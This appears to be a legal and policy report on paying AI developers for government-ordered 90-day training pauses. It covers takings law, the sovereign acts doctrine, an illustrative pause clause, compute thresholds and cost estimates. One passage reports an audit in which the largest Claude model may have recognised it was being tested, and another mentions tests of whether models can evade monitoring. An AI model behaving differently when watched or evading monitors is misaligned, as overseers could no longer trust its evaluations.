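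The Court said that whether a temporary ban is a taking depends on the circumstances, and that a ban of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". The landowners had dropped their argument based on the *Penn Central* factors after the trial court rejected it. That court had noted that people who bought lots in the area waited an average of 25 years before building a house, so a few years' delay upset few plans.

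Chief Justice Rehnquist thought the government should pay. He counted the ban as lasting almost six years, because a court order had blocked the agency's plan after the 32 months ended. He argued that a temporary ban on all use of the land is as bad for the owner as the government taking over a lease. He also pointed out that the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years.

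### Would a 90-day halt in AI training be a taking?

A developer would have a weak claim. A 90-day halt is less than a tenth as long as the Tahoe ban, and a ban on training would still let the company use its chips to serve customers. In a similar case, the Supreme Court held that a regulation banning the sale of eagle feathers, but not other uses of them, was not a taking.

The loss would be fairly small even if the chips stood idle. If a chip is useful for five years, 90 days is about 5 percent of its working life.

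The developer's best reply is that AI models lose value much faster than land. A half-trained model could be worth much less after a 90-day pause if foreign rivals had kept training, whereas a lakeside lot is worth about the same after a ban as before. The result might therefore depend on whether a court treated the property as that one model or as the company's whole business. *Tahoe-Sierra* favors the broader view, under which the loss looks smaller.

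The developer could also argue that it had no reason to expect a halt when it bought its chips. This argument is weaker for investments made since June 2026, because Anthropic now warns investors about further restrictions and several companies have asked for government limits on new models. A court could consider when the developer invested, but that would not decide the case by itself.

A safety halt that covered every developer would be easier to defend than one aimed at a single company. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Court thought a temporary ban was less likely to single out particular owners if it applied to a whole region. Each developer would also get something in return, because its American rivals would have to stop too. The June controls applied to only one company, and some people suspected the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain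 risk. But the controls were brief, and the letter had not directly ordered Anthropic to cut off American users.

The purpose of the halt would also matter. The Court has suggested that the government might not have to pay for denying an owner all use of a property if it does so under its authority to make safety rules. A halt based on evidence that a model is dangerous would fit this possible exception better than one meant to slow the whole industry.

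Repeated halts could strengthen the developer's claim. The Tahoe landowners wanted to argue that a series of temporary bans can add up to a taking, but the Court declined to consider the question. A developer that had been halted four times for 90 days each could raise it again.

The developer would probably also have to apply for any available exemption before claiming compensation, since a court can't judge the effect of a restriction until its extent is clear. The pause might end before officials answered.

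### Why a contractor might go unpaid

A developer with a federal contract might instead sue for breach. The government would rely on the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects it as a buyer or seller when one of its general laws or regulations prevents it from keeping a promise.

The US Supreme Court's *Horowitz v. United States* (1925) is the classic example. In December 1919, a New York man named Horowitz agreed to buy silk from the government's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it within a day or two of receiving his instructions. He found a buyer and asked for the shipment in February. But the US Railroad Administration, another federal agency, had banned sending silk by freight, so the silk stayed in Washington while its price fell. When it arrived in March, his buyer refused to take it, and Horowitz lost $10,811.84.

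The Court assumed that Horowitz had a valid contract but still awarded him nothing. The embargo was a "public and general" act, which would have delayed a private seller's silk too. Horowitz could not recover more from the government than he could have from that seller.

The government lost a much larger case over failing savings and loan associations, which are banks that mainly make home loans. Many of them collapsed in the 1980s, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all. Regulators therefore persuaded healthier institutions to take them over. The buyers often paid more than the failing institutions' assets were worth, and the regulators promised to let the buyers count the difference toward the capital reserves the law required.

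In 1989, Congress banned this accounting practice. Three institutions that had relied on the promise suddenly had too little capital. Regulators seized two, and the third survived by raising private money. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the government had broken its contracts and was liable.

The justices did not agree on why. Justice Souter, joined on this point by two others, wrote that a law is not "public and general" if a substantial part of its effect is to free the government from its contract promises. His second reason, which Justice O'Connor also accepted, was that a private company can use a change in the law as an excuse only if the contract assumed the change would not happen. These contracts were written to deal with that risk.

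An industry-wide pause on AI would be more like the silk embargo. Suppose an agency has hired a developer to train a model that defends its computer networks, and a 90-day halt would add $3 million to the cost. Whether the government would have to pay the developer for that increase would depend on who ordered the halt and why.

| Cause of the halt | What the developer could probably recover |
|---|---|
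| The contracting officer issues a stop-work order | The $3 million, if it proves the costs are allocable, and a reasonable profit |
| Congress bans all frontier training for 90 days | Extra time, but no money |
| Congress passes a law largely to escape AI contracts it regrets | Damages for breach |
| Congress bans all frontier training, but the contract puts the cost of such a law on the government | Whatever the contract promises |

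The developer would probably get extra time under a general ban, because standard federal contracts usually excuse delays that the government causes when it acts as a sovereign. Under a fixed-price contract, the developer would still absorb the $3 million. An agency that expected a general ban within a few days would therefore have a reason to wait for it instead of issuing its own order, even if the work was dangerous.

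The result is harder to predict if the government halts one developer by letter, as it did in June. Such an order is not general in the ordinary sense, and courts have rejected the sovereign acts defense when officials mainly targeted a particular company's contract rights. But the June letter had nothing to do with escaping a contract, so the government could argue that any harm to Anthropic's federal work was incidental to protecting national security.

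### Assigning the risk in advance

The government and the developer can avoid this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand who will pay if the law changes. In *Winstar*, the government objected that enforcing such an agreement would limit Congress's power to make laws. Souter and three other justices answered that Congress could still change the law, and that the contract only determined who bore the loss.

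Justice Scalia, writing for himself and two others, was more cautious. He thought courts should presume that a government has not agreed to restrict its own powers unless the contract says so unmistakably, though he found that these contracts did. An AI contract should therefore say plainly that the government will pay for a halt even if an industry-wide law requires it. A vague promise to treat the developer fairly would not be enough.

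The agency might instead want to pay less during a pause. Spencer Fane advises companies that buy AI services to negotiate lower fees for any period when a government order makes a model unavailable, and to settle who pays for any safeguards the government demands. An agency is also a customer, and its lawyers could reasonably ask why it should keep paying for a model it can't use.

A promise like this would normally cover only the work under the contract. Insuring a developer's private training runs would be much more expensive, and few agencies would have the authority or the money to do it.

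### Should the government pay?

The fairness argument for payment comes from takings law. The Supreme Court has often said that the Fifth Amendment is meant to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public should bear. If a pause protects everyone, it seems unfair to make one company cover the cost, particularly if the danger turns out not to exist.

This is less convincing when every developer has to stop, because the burden is then spread across the industry and no American company gains on another. The developers can also afford to stop. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. That would cover more than seven quarters of operating expenses at the third-quarter 2026 level, even with no revenue. But a small company that had just rented its first large cluster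 of chips might not survive 90 days without help.

Payment would probably do little to make companies obey a legal order. Anthropic complied within hours in June without a promise of payment, and Spencer Fane notes that it faced criminal penalties for refusing. Payment might do more to encourage companies to report problems. Amazon's research led to the June order, and a developer that has seen a rival lose its best products in an evening will think carefully before telling the government about a similar flaw in its own model.

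A duty to pay could also make officials more careful. If the Commerce Department had expected a large bill in June, it might first have checked whether weaker models could do the same thing. But this depends on whether the agency pays from its own budget. Takings awards normally come from a government-wide fund for court judgments, so the responsible agency may lose nothing, whereas it usually has to cover contract costs itself.

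The same caution could be dangerous in a real emergency. The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority worried that a duty to compensate landowners would make officials rush their planning or stop using temporary bans, and that without bans landowners would hurry to build before a plan was ready. Officials paying an AI developer by the day might likewise end a pause before they had finished testing the model, or never order one.

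Fully compensating Anthropic for its operating expenses during one 90-day pause would cost taxpayers about $17 billion, based on its expenses in the third quarter of 2026, and several other developers would want compensation too. Full compensation would also pay the most to the company with the largest and perhaps riskiest training run, and a developer that expected a paid pause would have less reason to avoid starting such a run.

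A narrower rule would avoid much of this. If a precautionary halt applies to one company, the government could pay that company's direct costs, such as idle staff and computing it can't cancel, but not its lost profits. It could pay nothing if the pause covers the whole industry or if the developer broke a safety rule.

The government could also wait for the investigation and pay only if investigators find no serious danger. This would compensate companies for false alarms without rewarding them for building something dangerous. But the officials who ordered the halt would save the government money by finding a danger, so somebody else would have to judge the evidence.

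## What would a clause that could pause AI training say, and what would it cost?

To pause AI training, a clause would have to cover work the government did not buy and require the government to pay costs that are not part of any federal contract. At 2026 prices, pausing a company of Anthropic's size for 90 days might cost the government from $0.6 billion to $6.5 billion, depending mostly on how much of the idle computing capacity the company could use for something else.

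### An illustrative clause

The clause described here is only an illustration, and no agency or company has proposed it. Its main sentence could read:

> The Agreements Officer may order the Developer in writing to halt any Covered Work for up to 90 days if an event listed in Schedule B has occurred, whether or not the Government pays for that work.

The last part matters most because the standard clause stops only work under the contract. The table compares the other terms with FAR's stop-work clause.

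| Term | Standard clause | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Covered work | Work the contract calls for | Named training runs, and research to make models more capable |
| Trigger | None needed | A listed test result, security incident or level of automated research |
| Deciding official | Contracting officer | Agreements officer, after a written finding by a technical evaluator |
| Notice | Written order, effective immediately | Written order with reasons; work stops within 24 hours |
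| Duration | 90 days, or less if the contract says so | Up to 90 days |
| Exemptions | None, but the officer may stop only part of the work | Security fixes, safety research up to a limit, and service to existing customers |
| Inspection | None | Outside evaluators see computing records and test results |
| Restart | Contractor must resume | Developer may resume, but does not have to |
| Extension | Only if both sides agree | One further 90 days if an independent panel approves |
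| Payment | Added cost allocable to the contract | Daily rates for idle computing and staff, less the value of other uses |
| Disputes | Left to other clauses and statutes | Panel reviews the order within 10 days; arguments about money wait |

A developer would be unwise to let an official stop its whole research program without a reason, so the list of triggers would probably take the longest to negotiate. The theft of a model would be easy to include. The amount of research that AI does by itself would be harder, but companies have begun to measure it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research and development computing in one week of July. The parties might agree on a review when that share reaches 30 percent and a possible pause at 50 percent.

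The 24 hours would let the developer save its work. Developers regularly store copies of a model during training, so they can stop a run and later continue from the latest copy.

The exemption for safety research needs a limit, because a developer could otherwise relabel much of its ordinary research as safety work. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in the same week. A limit of 12 percent would let the company double its safety research during a pause without leaving much room for relabeling.

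The dispute process has to be fast to be useful. Under DARPA's model agreement, one side has 30 days to answer a complaint and senior executives have another 30 to decide it. A developer could be 60 days into a 90-day pause before it got its first decision.

### Would a computing threshold work?

Laws on frontier AI usually identify the most powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

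A pause clause with the same threshold would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer. His colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

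The threshold might therefore still cover Anthropic's biggest training runs, but Kaplan doubts that this will last. He thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25. That would cover more models, but as methods improve, that threshold would eventually become too high as well.

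A contract depends less on a computing threshold than a law does. Legislators need a threshold because they write rules for companies they may never have heard of, but an agency negotiating with one developer can name the developer's next training run and any run that replaces it. A low threshold would then be useful mainly to stop the developer from continuing the same project under a new name.

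OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Developers would adopt "common limits" and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). They can measure the loss before reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

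Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor limit, partly because it doesn't measure what the model learns in the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index of overall ability (137 against 149). A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

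Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. A cap on pretraining could push them toward much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous, though his evidence is preliminary. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the smallest misbehaved most and the largest least, but the largest may have been the best at noticing it was being tested.

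Any fixed limit can quickly become outdated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At the new pace, the models would reach a limit in about one year that would have taken seven years at the old pace.

Kaplan would combine several measures: loss as an early warning, the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. This would suit a contract because a high reading on any of them could start a review, and the evaluator would then decide whether the evidence justified a pause.

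### Why research would have to stop too

Stopping only the training runs would achieve little, because researchers could spend the 90 days finding better methods and then train a stronger model than they had planned. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods. Computing power still matters a lot, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks applies only to pretraining. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The forecast depends on many uncertain assumptions, but even a postponement several times longer would be well under six weeks.

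*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to have more effect if the company keeps doing it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

A simple formula gives an idea of what restricting research could do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

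progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Suppose a developer cuts the share of its computing that goes to making models more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent but keeps the same amount of labor. Progress falls to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58 percent of its former speed. Over 90 days, the developer would lose about 37 days of progress. The real loss could be larger, because AI agents now do some of the labor and run on the same chips.

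The two percentages come from an example in Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes moving computing from research to customers. They would restrict any computing that helps make models more capable, even if it also helps safety. This includes experimenting with new methods, preparing training data, and using AI agents for such work. They admit the boundary is hard to define.

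### How inspectors could check

An official can see whether builders have left a construction site, but a data center looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that each company keep a record of every computing job, including the person responsible, the type of chip, the time and the data used. The company would sort the jobs into categories, and an outside auditor would check them.

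They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all its computing, a developer with Anthropic's costs could still hide about $6.4 million of computing a day. That would be enough for many small experiments, but probably not for a frontier training run.

Anthropic already plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Deciding what those evaluators may tell other people is harder. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic wanted to keep the information from its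 competitors.

A pause clause could allow redactions in public reports but not in what the evaluator shows the agreements officer. The developer would have to trust the government with its secrets, and the government would have to protect them.

### What a 90-day pause would cost

The payment under the illustrative clause follows a formula:

payment = days × (idle computing + retained staff) + restart cost − value of redirected resources

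This formula starts from what the developer spends each day on the work that stops. Courts' usual formula for overhead would not work well here because it allocates a company's overhead to one federal contract.

Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, a company that researches private firms. That is about $107 million a day. But part of that money went to serving customers, which could continue during a pause.

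The low case assumes that the pause idles a single large cluster. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for the Colossus cluster, which has more than 220,000 chips. The high case assumes that 66 percent of the company's computing stops, as in Dean and Larsen's example. That percentage is hypothetical because Anthropic has not published its actual figure.

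The other inputs are assumptions too:

- **Staff:** 1,000 people who each cost $500,000 a year in the low case, and 3,000 who each cost $1 million in the high case.
- **Restart:** two days of the stopped computing in the low case, and 14 days in the high case.
- **Redirected resources:** the company recovers 90 percent of the cost of the idle computing in the low case, and 25 percent in the high case.

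| 90-day pause of one developer | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Idle computing | $3.7 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Retained staff | $0.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Restart cost | $0.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Value of redirected resources | −$3.3 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| **Government's payment** | **$0.6 billion** | **$6.5 billion** |
| Lost sales, which the government does not pay | About $0 | $5.4 billion |

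The assumption about redirected resources makes the biggest difference. If the developer in the high case could also recover 90 percent, the payment would fall to about $2.4 billion. That recovery rate is quite plausible for a company short of computing capacity. Anthropic could serve customers with its idle chips and rent less of the expensive short-term capacity that cost it $5 billion in the third quarter. But it might not be able to cancel those rentals quickly, and some chips may suit training better than serving customers.

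The table counts the staff only as a cost. If they moved to safety research, their work would have some value to the company and perhaps more to the public, but the parties would struggle to agree on a price for it.

Lost sales are harder to estimate. Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. If a pause cost Anthropic one quarter's growth, the company would lose about $5.4 billion in sales that quarter, and more later if customers stayed with its rivals. If all its rivals paused too, it might lose almost nothing.

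These figures will soon be too low. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, so the same pause a year later could cost four times as much. Ordering four developers of Anthropic's size to pause would cost between about $2.3 billion and $26 billion in total at 2026 prices.

Even the low case for one developer is nearly 300 times the $2 million the Pentagon obligated to each of its 2025 agreements. No agency could promise this much without a large appropriation from Congress.

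### Which kind of agreement could hold the clause?

| Vehicle | Legal authority | Source of money | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | The agency's ordinary power to buy | The budget for the purchase | A customer, and access to courts and appeal boards |
| Other transaction agreement | For example, 10 U.S.C. § 4022 at the Pentagon or 42 U.S.C. § 7256 at the Energy Department | Research funds obligated to the project | Research money, and terms it can negotiate |
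| Condition on government computing or sites | The agency's control of its own facilities | Mostly existing facilities, plus money for any payment | Chips, electricity or scientific data |
| Standing-fee agreement | Probably a new statute | A fund that Congress sets aside for several years | A yearly fee, whether or not a pause happens |

A procurement contract is the most familiar of these, but it is an awkward way to control a company's private research. The agency would have to explain how the control related to what it was buying. It might argue that it depends on the developer's models and needs their successors to be safe. That argument would be easier to believe for a large purchase than for a few thousand chatbot subscriptions.

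An other transaction agreement gives the parties more freedom over the terms. The Pentagon's authority under § 4022 is for prototypes, but the prototype could be a system for pausing training. An agency might pay a developer to set up the records, the inspection process and the tools for stopping a training run, and test them with a one-week halt. This would cost much less than a real pause. Under DARPA's model, the company would generally keep the patents on what it invented, and the government would receive a free license.

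For a longer pause, the agency would have to obligate the money at the start, because the model agreement limits the government's liability to obligated funds.

The Department of Energy's sample agreement for the Genesis Mission is a partial precedent for attaching conditions to the use of government facilities. It lets a national laboratory stop a company's activities there if the company breaks the laboratory's safety or security rules. The sample doesn't mention payment for a stop, and it covers only activities with the laboratory. A broader condition would require the developer to accept a pause of all its frontier training in return for access.

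The government would have to offer a lot to interest a leading developer. A cluster like Colossus costs $15 billion a year to rent. A site with a ready supply of electricity might attract a developer for less money, since Colossus uses more than 300 megawatts.

A standing fee is the most direct approach, because the government would buy the right to order a pause instead of attaching that right to another purchase. Electricity grid operators similarly pay factories to be ready to cut their power use when supplies run short.

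The fee would mainly have to cover the losses that the government does not pay for during a pause. Suppose a developer sees a 10 percent chance each year of a 90-day order and expects such an order to cost it $5.4 billion in lost sales. Its expected loss is $540 million a year, so it would want a fee of at least that much. If the agreement guaranteed that all its main rivals would stop too, the developer might accept a small fraction of that amount.

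### Why a developer might sign

Anthropic might gain the most, because it is already delaying a training run without being paid for it. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors could therefore defend a contract that lowered profits for safety.

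Such a clause would appeal to OpenAI because it would bind the company's competitors. Pachocki's common limits depend on each company keeping its own commitment, whereas the government could enforce a contract.

Google and SpaceX have another reason to worry less about a pause, since both rent computing to Anthropic. If the government reimbursed Anthropic for its rent on Colossus while it sat idle, much of the money would go to SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. But both companies also have large businesses outside AI, so a fee of a few hundred million dollars might not persuade them to accept inspectors.

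Any of these companies might also sign because it expected legislation and preferred a paid pause to an unpaid one. That reason would disappear if Congress seemed unlikely to act.

### One developer or all of them?

If the government orders only one developer to pause, a rival could overtake it in 90 days. The agreement should therefore reserve individual orders for dangers specific to one company, such as the theft of its model. That developer would have good reasons to stop even without an order.

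For a danger common to the whole industry, the clause could require the government to order all signatories to stop training on the same day. If the government left one out, the others would not have to stop. One office would have to manage all the agreements, because officials at four agencies would be unlikely to act on the same day.

The White House accord of September 2026 would be a natural starting point for a pause clause. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the meeting on it, and the administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Its audits would supply some of the information needed for a pause, but companies can agree to audits much more easily than to stopping training.

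### What if a developer refuses to sign?

A company that did not sign could keep training while its rivals were paused, so each company would want the others to sign first. To remove the risk of signing early, the agreements could take effect only when all the leading developers had signed.

However, this would let a single company block the whole arrangement. The government could reserve its computing, sites and most sensitive data for signatories, but a rich company might still refuse to sign. Regulation would probably be the only reliable way to deal with a company determined to hold out, but it would also make the other companies wonder why they had needed contracts.

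A weaker version could start with two or three willing companies and release them from a pause if an outsider came close to overtaking them. This would limit their losses, but the pause would end just as the race became most intense.

### What about China?

In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their normal pace, a 90-day pause by all frontier US developers could use up a quarter to half of that lead.

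Amodei answers that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and lists three bills Amodei supports, including one on chip security. Tighter chip controls could make up for some of the time lost in a pause, but they would have to be in place beforehand.

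A long slowdown would need more than chip controls. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. A contract with American companies could help by giving inspectors experience they could use under a treaty, but US payments would not stop Chinese laboratories.

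### Inflated claims

A developer would have an incentive to exaggerate the cost of a pause. A factory paid to cut its power use can run its machines harder beforehand to make the cut look larger. Similarly, a developer that expected a stop-work order could start many unimportant experiments.

Fixed daily rates would prevent much of this. The parties could base them on the computing records and invoices from the previous quarter, before anyone knew a pause was coming. The rates would need regular updates, because spending that grows fourfold a year rises about 41 percent in 90 days. The developer would have to open its records to auditors before it received any payment, which would be a large change from the fixed-amount agreements of 2025.

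A subtler problem is that a developer might want to be paused. If an expensive training run was going badly, the developer would welcome 90 days of government money. The technical evaluator could refuse to recommend a pause that the evidence did not support, but the developer could influence that evidence by reporting its results in the most alarming way.

The government could therefore pay less than the full cost, for example 80 percent. In the high case, the developer would bear about $1.3 billion of the $6.5 billion, plus any lost sales, so it would have little reason to seek a pause. But it would also have more reason to hide a real danger. A bonus for reporting problems early might offset this, as long as it was too small to make false alarms profitable.
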